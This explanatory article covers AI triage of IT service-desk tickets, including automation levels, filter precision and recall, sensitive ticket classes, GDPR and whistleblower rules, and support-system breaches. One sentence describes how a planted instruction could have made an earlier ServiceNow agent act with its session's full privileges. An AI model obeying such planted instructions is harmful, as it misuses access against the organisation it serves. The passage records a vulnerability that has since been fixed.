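# Human review in AI-assisted IT ticket triage: routing rules, sensitive cases and automatic closure

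## How a service desk handles tickets and what AI now does there

An IT service desk takes in employees' technical problems and requests and sees them through to an answer. It records each one as a ticket, which someone then has to triage by deciding its category, its priority and the team that gets it. For a long time, people did this by reading each ticket. By 2018, a machine-learning system was assigning tickets at a large Turkish bank, and in 2026 several software makers sell AI agents that can take a ticket from arrival to closure.

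Most tickets are about passwords, laptops and access rights. A few concern an illness, a dismissal, an accusation of misconduct or an intrusion into the company's systems, and they come in through the same form as the rest. The decisions AI can safely take over, and those a person should review, depend on how the desk handles tickets.

### One ticket from intake to closure

Suppose an accountant works from home and her VPN, the encrypted connection to the company network, has dropped every ten minutes since Monday. She is the reporter, the person who raises the ticket. She will probably call or write. ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026*, which draws on two surveys from late 2025, reports that 27% of users turn to the phone first, 22% to email and 13% to an AI chatbot.

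The desk first decides what kind of ticket it has. If a user's VPN worked last week and fails now, the failure is an incident, which means an unplanned fault in a service. If the user were asking for VPN access for the first time, the ticket would be a service request, which the desk fulfils by a standard procedure. The desk would put the VPN failure in a category such as "network, remote access".

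The desk then assigns the ticket a priority. A whole finance department cut off on the last day of the quarter would rank higher than one accountant with a bad connection. Desks promise to respond to a ticket or fix the problem within a set time, called the service-level target, which is shorter for urgent tickets. *DeepTriage* (2020), a paper on incidents in cloud services, describes a severity scale from 0 to 4. A severity-4 incident has low impact and typically allows two or three days. For high-priority incidents, the system calls the engineer on duty, then a second engineer if the first does not answer.

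The ticket then goes into a team's queue, the list of tickets that the team works through and its members can read. Help desks typically have three tiers. According to IT Brew's *How automation is impacting the help desk*, tier 1 deals with email, access and Wi-Fi, tier 2 with servers and backups, and tier 3 with architecture problems, security incidents and faulty code. Escalation means sending a ticket to people with more expertise or authority. The accountant's ticket starts in tier 1, where someone has her reinstall the VPN program. That does not help, so the ticket moves to the network team.

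Assigning a ticket to the right team is difficult. Before IsBank, the largest private bank in Turkey, automated this step, 50 mostly non-technical clerks took the calls and chose among some 53 development teams, using spreadsheets that matched keywords to teams (Aktas and Yilmaz, *Automated Issue Assignment*, 2021). A team that received the wrong report often sent it back to the clerks, who tried again. *TaDaa* (2022) identifies three bottlenecks: finding the right group, finding the right person within it, and making the repair. If a ticket reaches the wrong person, it goes back to a queue.

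A network engineer eventually finds a faulty timeout setting, corrects it and marks the ticket resolved. The accountant can still object until the ticket is closed, after which normally nobody works on it again. Desks do not always ask users whether the fix worked. When ITSM.tools asked users what their IT support should improve, the most common answer, given by 18%, was that it should confirm the problem is solved before closing the ticket.

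### Five things AI may do to a ticket

"AI triage" covers actions of very different weight, and a desk can allow one without allowing the next.

| What the AI does | How a person undoes it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a label | Ignores the suggestion | A few seconds of reading |
| Applies a label | Edits the field | Time lost under the wrong priority |
| Routes the ticket | Moves it to another queue | Days of waiting; the wrong people have read it |
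| Answers the reporter | Sends a correction | Whatever the reporter did on the strength of the answer |
| Closes the ticket | Reopens it | Delay, or a problem that nobody takes up again |

Products exist at every level of automation, and the level often depends more on the settings than on the product. Atlassian's *Use the Jira Triage Agent to categorize and route work items* describes an agent that suggests labels and possible duplicates for a person to review. Atlassian's Request Router proposes a priority when someone asks for one in a chat, but inside an automation rule it can update the fields of incoming tickets without a request (*Work with Request Router*). At IsBank, the system routes every report, and the clerks cannot change its choice. At the most automated level, BigPanda, which makes IT operations software, offers an agent that closes incidents when they match resolution patterns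 it has learned from earlier ones.

Makers disagree somewhat about whether closing a ticket is reversible. Atlassian's *Get started with Request Resolver* lists it among the "irreversible actions" at which its agent usually pauses, along with deleting files and sending external email. ServiceNow's *Configure L1 Service Desk Specialist AI Worker from SOW* (2026) includes "reopened" as an ordinary outcome on its performance charts. Atlassian's caution is reasonable because, although a person can reopen a ticket with a click, someone first has to notice that it was wrongly closed. When a ticket goes to the wrong queue, the people working that queue will notice that it isn't theirs. A wrongly closed ticket is no longer in any queue, so the reporter has to notice the mistake and come back. Someone whose connection keeps dropping will do that, but someone who needed courage to write in the first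 place may not.

Answering a ticket often involves changing another system, such as resetting a password or granting access, and how hard the change is to undo depends on that system. King and Mendis (2026), in *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, recommend starting with work that is repetitive and easy to reverse, and in their own tool a person approves every operation that writes data. One reason for this caution appears in ServiceNow's release notes. In an earlier version, one component of its service desk agent acted with all the privileges of the session that started it, so a planted instruction could have made it submit requests with those privileges. ServiceNow has since narrowed the agent's roles.

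### What the 2026 products do, and who uses them

ServiceNow, a large maker of service desk software, launched its Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) reports that a demonstration video showed it helping an employee who could not log in to a VPN. The agent classifies the ticket, looks for a remedy in help articles and similar past tickets, and proposes a solution to the person who filed it. Before it acts, it scores its proposed answer, and if the score stays below a threshold, it hands the ticket to a person with a record of what it tried. In "autopilot" mode it posts solutions directly, while in "copilot" mode a person approves them first. Customers can also have it hold sensitive work for review, but this helps only those who have already worked out which tickets are sensitive.

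Atlassian's Request Resolver offers a similar choice between supervised and autonomous modes, and starts in supervised mode. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* recommends autonomous mode for requests that have a consistent solution and are unlikely to contain sensitive data, such as requests for access to an application. Atlassian does not offer this mode for onboarding new employees, and says it did not design the mode for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

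The published success rates are claims by vendors and their customers. ServiceNow claims that its AI specialist resolves cases 99% faster than its human agents and, according to IT Brief UK, that AI handles more than 90% of its own employees' IT requests. Techzine reports the City of Raleigh's claim that its virtual agent resolves 98% of its IT tickets. Docusign's 90%, which Fortune (2026) mentions alongside such results, is a target. A 99% reduction in time would cut a six-hour case to under four minutes, but the comparison is fair only if people and software received equally difficult tickets. A resolution rate also means little without knowing how many of the people who submitted tickets came back or gave up.

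Estimates of AI adoption range from 5% to 90%, but the surveys use different thresholds, from running a pilot to daily use. OpenText's *AI in ITSM and ESM* reports that 90% of organisations are piloting or deploying AI. ITSM.tools found that 74% of organisations used it in at least one service management team, and Vendrov's *AI in ITSM hits 61% adoption* reports 61% from a survey of 718 IT professionals. ITPro's *AI adoption rates aren't matching IT hype* cites a survey by the software firm Auvik in which only 5% of respondents used AI in their daily work. Vendors were involved in all four surveys.

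The figures are more consistent on how far organisations let AI act alone. Vendrov puts full autonomous execution at 3.3% and use only for guidance and questions at 42%. In the ITSM.tools survey, 16% said their organisation fully trusts AI to make and carry out operational decisions, while 36% said theirs leaves the final decision to people. That survey predates ServiceNow's launch, and the shares may have risen since. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey from May and June, found that IT is among the functions where companies most often report using AI agents at scale.

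The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations and found that 28% of AI projects fully succeed and 20% fail outright. Service management did better. PC Gamer's *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30%* reports that 53% of managers had success there and in cloud operations. In September, Gartner (2026) listed service desk automation among the AI uses that IT leaders pursue most, at 54%, but warned that the popular uses rarely bring the highest returns.

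### The case for automation

The plainest argument for automating ticket assignment is volume. IsBank's clerks handled about 8,000 reports a month and estimated that choosing a team took 30 seconds each time. That makes 67 hours a month, or about five months of one person's work a year. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (Mandal, Malhotra and colleagues, 2018) reports a far larger saving, 23,000 hours a year, from an IBM system that assigns over 40,000 emails a month. That figure implies roughly three minutes per email, six times IsBank's estimate, so the calculated saving depends heavily on how long a dispatcher is assumed to take.

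The person who reports a problem gains a shorter wait. IsBank's system chooses a team in under a second, and the average time to close a report fell from 3.26 days to 2.61 after the bank introduced it. Aktas and Yilmaz compared the two months before with the two months after, but the bank also changed its process at the same time. A team that received a report by mistake now passed it on directly instead of returning it to the clerks. It is therefore uncertain how much of the fall the software caused. The vendor SolarWinds reports a similar fall, from 27.42 hours to 22.55, among organisations that switched on its generative AI features. In its 2026 survey, however, 52% of IT professionals said that their workload had grown since they adopted AI, and 44% said that they spent more time maintaining it than using its output.

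Human dispatchers make many mistakes. At IsBank they chose the right team for 86.4% of reports, which leaves about 1,090 wrong choices a month. Mandal and colleagues found a similar accuracy, about 85%, in the audit logs of three helpdesk providers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that 14.3% of the incidents people detected were reassigned to another team. Reassignment is a rougher measure of error, since some problems need several teams. That may also explain why *UFTR* (2020), with half a million archived tickets, could report only that the first group resolved more than half of them.

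People also need time to learn. When a change of systems at IsBank redistributed the teams' responsibilities, the clerks' accuracy fell from 88.9% to 81.9% and took about two and a half months to recover, although the change touched only 19% of reports. (Software has the same weakness. Mandal and colleagues added hand-written rules partly because a trained model knows nothing of a team that management created last week.)

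Automation can be worth having without being more accurate than people. IsBank's system chose correctly in 83.1% of cases and made about 260 more errors a month than the clerks had, but reports still closed sooner. The IBM system scored between 88.7% and 92.7% in tests, compared with 85% for human dispatchers, but it could leave tickets it was unsure of to a person, while the dispatchers had to decide on every ticket. The two are therefore close on ordinary tickets. Speed does not make up for a wrong choice, however. Craig Mackereth of the support company Rimini Street told IT Brew that a desk can end up "doing the wrong thing faster" if it automates on top of poor records.

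### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

All these accuracy figures are averages over every ticket, so they can hide poor results on the few tickets where a mistake does serious harm. For example, a hypothetical desk receives 10,000 tickets a month, of which 100 are sensitive, meaning that exposure, delay or wrong handling could seriously harm a person or the organisation. The desk closes 6,000 tickets automatically, with no person deciding on the individual ticket.

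The share of sensitive tickets, here 1%, is the base rate. Suppose the desk installs a filter that catches 90 of the 100 sensitive tickets but also flags 5% of the 9,900 routine ones, or 495. The 10 sensitive tickets it lets through are misses, and the 495 routine tickets it flags are false alarms. ServiceNow had to correct false alarms in its own agent, which misclassified details such as a caller's signature as exposed personal data and handed over tickets it would otherwise have resolved.

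Two measures describe the filter. Recall is the share of the sensitive tickets that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged tickets that are in fact sensitive:

Recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

Precision = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About five of every six flags are false alarms because so few tickets are sensitive, even though the filter correctly clears 95% of routine tickets. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tickets were sensitive, the same filter would catch 900 and raise 450 false alarms, so 67% of its flags would be correct.

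Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging the filter. The filter classifies 9,495 of 10,000 tickets correctly, or 95%, but one that never flagged anything would score 99% and miss every sensitive ticket.

The same arithmetic applies to closure. If sensitive tickets were as likely as any others to be among the 6,000 that the desk closes automatically, 60 would close each month without a person's decision. If the desk kept every flagged ticket out of automatic closure, and the 10 unflagged sensitive tickets closed at the usual rate, 6 would close this way.

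## What makes a ticket sensitive

A ticket is sensitive if exposure, delay or wrong handling could do serious harm. Exposure means that someone who should not read the ticket does. Delay means that nobody acts in time, and wrong handling means that a person or a program takes the wrong action, such as resetting a password for an impostor. A filter's recall depends on how the desk judges these harms, because that judgment determines which tickets count as sensitive.

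Because the definition depends on what could happen, a ticket's topic and tone are not enough to show whether it is sensitive. An angry complaint about a slow laptop is routine, but a polite one-line request to give a manager access to a colleague's mailbox may be sensitive.

### Urgency, severity and confidentiality

Neither urgency nor technical severity is a good guide to whether a ticket is sensitive. Desks already rank tickets by urgency, meaning how soon someone needs an answer. A printer that fails just before a board meeting is very urgent, but if the technician comes too late, the directors can read the figures from a screen. Mishandling a request that isn't due for three weeks can do far more damage. Technical severity means how badly a service is failing and for how many people. Someone who asks for a new program isn't reporting a fault, so her ticket goes to the bottom of any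 severity scale, whatever her reason for asking.

Taken literally, the definition also covers a company-wide outage, since a delay in handling one can seriously harm the organisation. Including outages changes little, because engineers already respond quickly to high-priority tickets. The sensitive label matters most for tickets that rank low on the priority scale.

Confidentiality limits who may read something. It overlaps with sensitivity, but the two are different. A password request contains no secret, yet it can let an intruder in if the desk grants it to the wrong person. A plan to repaint the canteen may be confidential until it is announced, even though an early leak would hurt nobody. Service desk software supports confidentiality better than sensitivity. Julie Mohr of the research firm Forrester, writing with McKeon-White, observes that most platforms let a company restrict a help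 article to certain roles. They do not let the company mark a topic as one that AI may look up but only a person may answer.

### Four sources of sensitivity

The most obvious source of sensitivity is the ticket's content, for example when an employee mentions a diagnosis, accuses a colleague or attaches a screenshot that shows other people's salaries. Software that sorts tickets by their text can detect this source more easily than the others.

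A ticket's sensitivity also depends on the person it concerns, who is often not the person who reported it. A request for a colleague's new extension number is harmless unless the colleague changed it to escape a stalker. Resetting a trainee's password takes the same steps as resetting the finance director's, but an impostor could do much more harm with the director's account.

A ticket can also be sensitive because of the action requested. "Please forward Anna's mail to me while she is away" contains no intimate detail, but the desk would be giving someone else access to Anna's correspondence.

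Finally, a ticket's sensitivity depends on who would read it. A note about a hospital appointment does little harm if only the person who arranges leave sees it, but more if forty technicians who know the reporter do. Access by colleagues was one issue in a German dispute. The North Rhine Medical Service, which assesses for health insurers whether people are fit to work, had assessed one of its own employees. According to datenrecht.ch, the man learned of the report from his doctor and asked a colleague in the IT department to photograph it for him. He then sued, arguing among other things that his colleagues should not have had access to his health data.

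The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 9(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, adds no requirement about colleagues' access to the sensitive data Article 9 covers, though national law can add one, according to Taylor Wessing's *Analysis of the ECJ ruling C-667/21 of 21 December 2023* (2023). In June 2024 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer may process such data under a legal mandate, according to Fingerle in *Labor Law*. Because Article 9(3) does not settle which technicians may read a colleague's ticket, the employer has to decide that when it sets up its queues.

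### Three example tickets

Suppose a desk's keyword filter searches for "dismissal", "disciplinary", "harassment", "sick", "disability", "hacked" and "phishing". The desk receives three tickets in one week.

On Tuesday a department head writes: "Please remove all of Daniel Brandt's access on Friday at 4 p.m. and have someone collect his laptop." The company will dismiss Daniel at that time, and he does not know yet. The filter finds no match. The desk could add "remove" and "access" to its list, but both words also appear in tickets about finished projects and departing contractors. Even a careful reader could not tell from the text whether Daniel is being dismissed or has resigned. If he had resigned, he would have known for weeks that he was leaving. Only the department head or the personnel office can tell the desk which it is.

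The request itself is ordinary. The US standards institute NIST, in security guidance that Open Security Architecture reproduces, says organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling the people affected. It calls timely action essential when an organisation dismisses someone for cause. If a friend of Daniel's reads the ticket on Tuesday, Daniel may learn of his dismissal from a colleague. If nobody acts until Monday, he keeps his access over the weekend. An AI agent would also do harm by carrying out the request on arrival, because Daniel would be unable to log in on Wednesday and would ask the service desk why.

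The next ticket comes from Elena: "Someone seems to be reading my email. Messages show as opened before I get to them, and yesterday Mark in IT mentioned something I had only told my sister." Mark administers the mail system, and tickets about email go to a queue he shares with two colleagues. The filter again finds nothing. Adding "reading my email" to the filter would catch Elena's ticket, but not one worded "he knows things he shouldn't".

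Better classification would make this case worse. The ticket really is about email, so the more reliably the software recognises the category, the more surely Mark receives the complaint about himself. He could then delete the access logs or take it out on Elena. To prevent this, the system would have to compare the people in the ticket with the members of the queue, and the next reporter may not give a name. (Elena may also be wrong. A forgotten tablet at home can mark messages as opened, so Mark has an interest in discretion too.)

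Ruth writes, "I'm back from sick leave on 2 November. Could you install a screen reader on my laptop before then?" A screen reader reads on-screen text aloud, mainly for people who are blind or have low vision. The filter flags her ticket because it contains the word "sick". Without her first sentence, the filter would have missed the ticket, and a crude rule that matches "screen" might have sent it to the team that repairs monitors. Everyone with access to that queue could then guess at her condition before she had decided whom to tell. If the screen reader is installed late, she will return to a computer she cannot use.

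People who submit tickets seldom write with a filter in mind, and US law does not require them to. Under the *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) from the EEOC, the federal agency against workplace discrimination, an employee may ask for an adjustment in "plain English". Corada's *How must an individual request a reasonable accommodation?* reproduces the EEOC's example of a woman who tells her supervisor that medical treatments make it hard for her to arrive on time. That counts as a request, although it contains no word on the desk's list. The EEOC also advises federal agencies that their procedures should not require words such as "disability".

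The same guidance affects who may see Ruth's ticket. Corada's *May an employer tell other employees* explains that an employer may not tell coworkers that someone is receiving an adjustment, because this usually reveals a disability. Someone has to install the program, but other staff working the queue don't need to see Ruth's name beside it.

### The main classes

Most sensitive tickets fall into a few classes, and some fall into more than one. Elena's complaint, for example, may concern both misconduct and a security breach.

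| Class | A typical ticket | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Health and disability | Ruth's screen reader | Colleagues learn of a condition; the employee cannot work |
| Personnel matters | Daniel's access on Friday | The employee hears of a dismissal from the wrong person |
| Misconduct reports | Elena's complaint about Mark | The accused reads it, destroys evidence or retaliates |
| Suspected breaches | "I typed my password into a page that looked odd" | An intruder gains hours or days |
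| Identity and access resets | "New phone. Please send my login code to this number" | The desk hands an account to an impostor |
| Legal requests | "A former customer wants a copy of all her data" | The company misses a deadline, or discloses or deletes the wrong records |
| Threats to someone's safety | "My ex-husband set up this laptop and always knows where I am" | A warning waits in a queue while someone is in danger |

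The classes need different kinds of care. Secrecy matters little for an access reset, where the main danger is giving access to the wrong person. For a suspected breach, speed matters most. The GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator. If an employee reports a lost laptop at 6 p.m. on Friday and the hardware team first reads the ticket at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. Lawyers might disagree about when the employer became aware, so it would be unwise to assume that the 72 hours began on Monday.

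The deadline may get longer. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to seek a 96-hour deadline and to limit the duty to breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. They still have to negotiate the changes, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### What the law defines

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*, a page by the Irish regulator, lists them:

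- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify a person
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

Data concerning health are personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status, a definition repeated in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Data concerning health*. Under Recital 35 of the GDPR, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, this includes information on a disability, whatever its source. The law prohibits organisations from processing such data except in limited circumstances, for instance with the person's explicit consent.

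Ruth never names a condition, but her readers can infer one. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in a Lithuanian case, where officials' published declarations of interests could reveal their sexual orientation through a partner's name. It held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a protected characteristic indirectly, through "deduction or cross-referencing" (quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *Special category edition*). Ruth's request would therefore probably fall under Article 9 even without the words "sick leave".

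Article 9 is still a poor definition of a sensitive ticket, because a desk that relied on it alone would miss some of its worst cases and flag many trivial ones. It doesn't cover Daniel's dismissal or an impostor's request for a login code. A message like "I'm at home with a cold, can I keep the loan laptop until Thursday?" would be flagged because it contains health data, though it is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The categories could also change. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) counts them among the rules that the European Commission's proposal reopens.

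Elena's complaint involves a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. It protects people who report breaches, or reasonable suspicions of breaches, of EU law in certain areas, including privacy, personal data and network security. Private companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel that unauthorised staff cannot access, and must appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Mark is neither authorised to see such reports nor impartial.

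Under the directive, nobody beyond the authorised staff may learn Elena's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, without her explicit consent. Deleting her name would not be enough, because Mark would recognise the remark about her sister. The channel must also protect third parties mentioned in a report, such as Mark. Member states must provide penalties for anyone who breaches the duty to keep the reporter's identity confidential.

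However, an IT service desk is rarely the official channel, and employees may not know the difference. When a report reaches the wrong staff at a public authority, the EU directive requires them to forward it promptly and unchanged to those responsible, without disclosing anything that could identify the people involved. The directive has no equivalent rule for companies, but a company could adopt this one for its own service desk. Elena may not be fully protected if she writes to the service desk, because the directive ties protection to the channels it describes. National laws may go further, and they may cover complaints such as bullying that can fall outside EU law.

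### Sensitivity that appears later

A ticket that starts out routine can become sensitive during the exchange. For example, a woman reports a slow laptop, and a technician asks whether she recognises all the programs that start with it. She answers that she does not recognise two of them, that her ex-husband set up the laptop, and that he always seems to know where she is. A filter applied only to her first message would miss these details.

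A ticket can become sensitive without any change to its text. Elena's complaint might be safe in a restricted queue, which only a few named people can read, until someone notices the word "email" and moves it to Mark's team. A ticket can also become less sensitive over time. After Daniel's meeting on Friday, the date is no longer secret, but the dismissal is still private.

The effect on recall can be large. Suppose 30 of the hypothetical desk's 100 sensitive tickets look routine until a later message. A filter that reads only first messages and catches 90% of the other 70 finds 63. It misses 37 tickets in total, compared with 10 in the previous calculation. The desk therefore has to check a ticket again when new information arrives, when the ticket changes queue, and before a person or program acts on it. The system in *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks for new information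 by analysing the conversation after each new customer message.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of routine tickets and the errors were independent, five checks would flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the 9,900 routine tickets at least once. That is about 2,240 false alarms, compared with 495 from a single check, and fewer than one in twenty flagged tickets would be sensitive. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the same filter run on much the same text tends to give the same result.

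### Does a broad definition make every ticket sensitive?

The Court of Justice's reading of Article 9 partly supports this objection. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* reports that data falls under the article if a protected characteristic could be inferred from it. Most tickets carry a name, which often suggests an ethnic origin or a religion, and a request to move a Friday appointment may hint at a day of prayer. With enough imagination, one can think of a way for any ticket to harm somebody. But if a person spent three minutes on each of the desk's 10,000 monthly tickets, the review would take 500 hours, and the 100 tickets that matter would get no more attention than the rest.

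The definition used here is narrower: it requires a serious harm and a plausible way for it to happen. The desk should be able to state who would suffer, and through which reader, delay or action. It can do this in one sentence for Daniel's ticket, but would have to invent facts to do it for the accountant whose VPN keeps dropping. Her ticket may still contain personal data that the company must protect, but that does not mean a person has to decide on it.

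Access resets are the hardest case because a desk gets so many of them. If every reset counted as sensitive, the share of sensitive tickets would be far above the 1% in the example. A desk can reasonably treat a reset as routine when the reporter passes a fixed identity check and the account has ordinary rights. It would count the reset as sensitive if the reporter cannot pass the check, asks to skip it or wants access to a powerful account. This keeps the number of sensitive tickets manageable, but an impostor who passes the check will get through, so the desk needs a strong check.

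People will still disagree about what counts as serious. For a doubtful ticket, the desk can compare the consequences of a false alarm with those of a miss. At three minutes each, the 495 false alarms take about 25 hours a month, which may not be worthwhile for a class in which errors are easy to correct. But once Mark has read Elena's complaint, no one can undo the disclosure, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms among possible misconduct reports to avoid one such miss.

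## How much of a ticket the model should see

An AI model that triages tickets has to read them before anyone knows which ones are sensitive, so it would read Elena's complaint even if the desk later kept the complaint from Mark. The complaint could then leak through the systems around the model, which copy what it reads into logs, search indexes and training data. Some of those copies may sit on another company's servers. Sending less text reduces what can leak, but if the desk sends too little, the model may not recognise that a ticket is sensitive.

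### The data minimisation principle

The GDPR's data minimisation principle, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose of processing it. UK law has the same wording, and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to identify the minimum personal data they need and hold no more.

The minimum data needed depends on the purpose. To send the accountant's VPN fault to the network team, a model needs her description of the fault, but not her name or phone number. To decide whether a request for a new password is genuine, the desk has to know who is asking. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* points out that the principle sets no absolute limit on volume. A desk may therefore send a model ten pages of error messages if the model needs them, but including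 one unnecessary line about an illness could breach the principle.

The word "adequate" matters too, because an organisation can hold too little data for its purpose. The ICO notes that people have a right to complete inadequate data.

Four other measures that protect personal data are easy to confuse with minimisation. The table shows what each would do for Ruth, who is returning from sick leave and needs a screen reader.

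| Measure | What it does to Ruth's ticket | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The form does not ask why she needs the program, and the model receives only the request | Whatever Ruth writes unasked |
| Redaction | Software removes "sick leave" before the model reads the text | Details that the software overlooks |
| Pseudonymisation | A code such as "user 4071" replaces her name | A key that links the code to her, and a text that may identify her anyway |
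| Access control | Only certain people and programs can open the ticket | The full text, for them and for anyone who steals their credentials |
| Short retention | The desk deletes the ticket after 90 days | Everything, for 90 days |

None of these replaces the others. Legiscope's *GDPR Data Minimisation and Storage Limitation in Practice* notes that a short retention period does not justify collecting unnecessary data, and that collecting only a few fields does not justify keeping them indefinitely.

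### What support records contain when they leak

In autumn 2023 an intruder had access for almost three weeks to the customer support system of Okta, which provides login services to other businesses. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the intruder reached files associated with 134 customers. Some were HAR files, which record browser traffic to help support staff reproduce a fault. These files contained session tokens, the codes a website uses to recognise a logged-in user, and the intruder used the tokens to take over five customers' sessions.

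Okta overlooked the downloads for 14 days because the intruder opened files from a separate "Files" tab instead of from within a support case. This created a different type of log entry, which the investigators had not examined. Okta later added, in *October Customer Support Security Incident*, that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used that support system. For 99.6% of them, the report held no other contact details. Names and email addresses were still useful to an attacker, because many of these users were administrators and so good targets for a fraudulent email.

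In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials to get into Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep their support cases. The credentials connected those accounts to Drift, a website chat agent made by Salesloft. One victim was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They got no attachments, but the text included contact details, correspondence and 104 API tokens, which are codes that let a program act on a customer's account. Cloudflare does not ask for these tokens, but customers had pasted them into their cases while describing a problem.

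Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers searched the exported records for passwords and keys to cloud services. Some of what they found may have remained useful for months. TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach* reports that a hacker group claims to have used credentials from the Drift data to enter the outsourcing company's systems. Telus Digital has confirmed an intrusion, but the account of how it began comes from the hackers.

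Attachments can be more sensitive than a ticket's text. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that a breach may have exposed government ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Discord attributes the breach to its support contractor, 5CA, but BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025) reports that 5CA denies its systems were compromised.

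A 2026 breach at the accounting firm EY is the closest case to an internal service desk. EY's tax teams sent tickets to their own IT staff through another company's platform, and these tickets could include documents with clients' tax information, according to the notice quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Ernst & Young (EY) Investigates Data Breach Involving Third-Party Support Tickets*. TechRadar's *Ernst & Young reveals data breach following hack on support system* reports that intruders had access from 28 March to 12 April and that EY noticed on 23 April. The stolen data included Social Security and payment card numbers, according to SecurityWeek's *Ernst & Young Data Breach Affects Personal, Financial Information*. Claims Journal's *Goldman Sachs Ensnared in EY Data Breach Earlier This Year* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says it also included Goldman Sachs data. The clients did not write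 these tickets, so a warning on the intake form would not have reached them.

None of these accounts identifies a triage model as the cause. But a model that works on tickets needs credentials to read them, as Drift did, and anyone who steals those credentials can read whatever the model could. A triage model hardly needs last year's tickets unless the desk has a specific use for them, just as a chatbot that greets website visitors hardly needs access to every past support case.

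### From the intake form to deletion

The easiest place to remove personal data is the intake form, because nobody has to protect or delete what the desk never collects. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a rail operator that made passengers choose between "Mr" and "Ms" when booking, as Legiscope reports. By the same reasoning, a request for software rarely needs a compulsory "reason" field. Ruth's form could ask which program she wants and by when. It doesn't need to ask for her laptop model, because the desk can look that up from her login.

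People will still write more than the form requests, and they will attach files. A screenshot of an error message often shows an open mailbox behind it. Channel Futures' *Okta Confirms Breach of Support Case Management System* reports that Okta recommends removing credentials and session tokens from a HAR file before sharing it. Few office workers would know how, so the desk should have software do it on upload. The model can usually triage a ticket without seeing the attachment, though it may need to know that there is one and whether it is an image or a log. The file name is also best left out, since a name like "termination_letter_brandt.pdf" would reveal Daniel's dismissal.

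A ticket record also contains information the reporter didn't enter, such as job title, manager, phone number and earlier tickets. To choose a category, the model needs the subject, the description and perhaps the affected service. If priority depends on whether the reporter has a powerful account, a local program can look that up and send "yes" or "no" instead of "finance director". Internal comments can also be left out. Cloudflare's cases included remarks between its sales and support staff.

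The desk then sends the remaining text to the model, often more than once. ByteDance uses TickIt to escalate cloud customers' tickets, and the system checks each ticket again after every customer message. It processed 654,901 messages in 20,066 tickets, about 33 per ticket. If half came from customers and a similar system sent the whole conversation each time, the desk would send a confession in the opening message to the model about 16 times. Sending only the new message and a short summary of the rest would avoid most of that repetition, although the summary might omit an important detail.

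Some systems also add old tickets to the model's prompt as examples. When Liu and colleagues did this in TickIt, recall rose from 82.1% to 89.2%. The drawback is that text from one person's ticket ends up in the prompt for another's. A desk could use a fixed set of invented examples instead, though these might not work as well as real tickets similar to the new one.

For most tickets, the model's log could hold only the ticket number and version, the model's decision, its score and the time. Someone investigating a wrong decision could then open the ticket itself, under its own access rules. Developers like to log a model's full input and output because it helps them find faults, but a log with the full text would be a second ticket archive, probably open to a different group of people.

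Search indexes create another copy. To find similar tickets, software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely two lists v and w point in the same direction:

similarity = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

A similarity value near 1 means that the texts are about much the same thing. Anyone who can query the index can search for "employee dismissal" and see that a ticket about Daniel comes up, even though the embedding itself looks anonymous. In TickIt, the model first summarises the technical problem and names the product, and the software embeds only this summary. With a similarity threshold of 0.88, TickIt found duplicates among escalated tickets with a precision of 93.2% and a recall of 84.7%. An index can therefore be useful for finding duplicates without containing the whole conversation.

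Liu and colleagues trained TickIt's model further on old tickets that staff had labelled, which raised its recall from 82.1% to 91.2% while precision stayed at about 82%. All of TickIt's recall figures are probably too high, because the test used 160 tickets that the system had already escalated and staff had then rated. The test therefore left out any tickets that the system should have escalated but never did.

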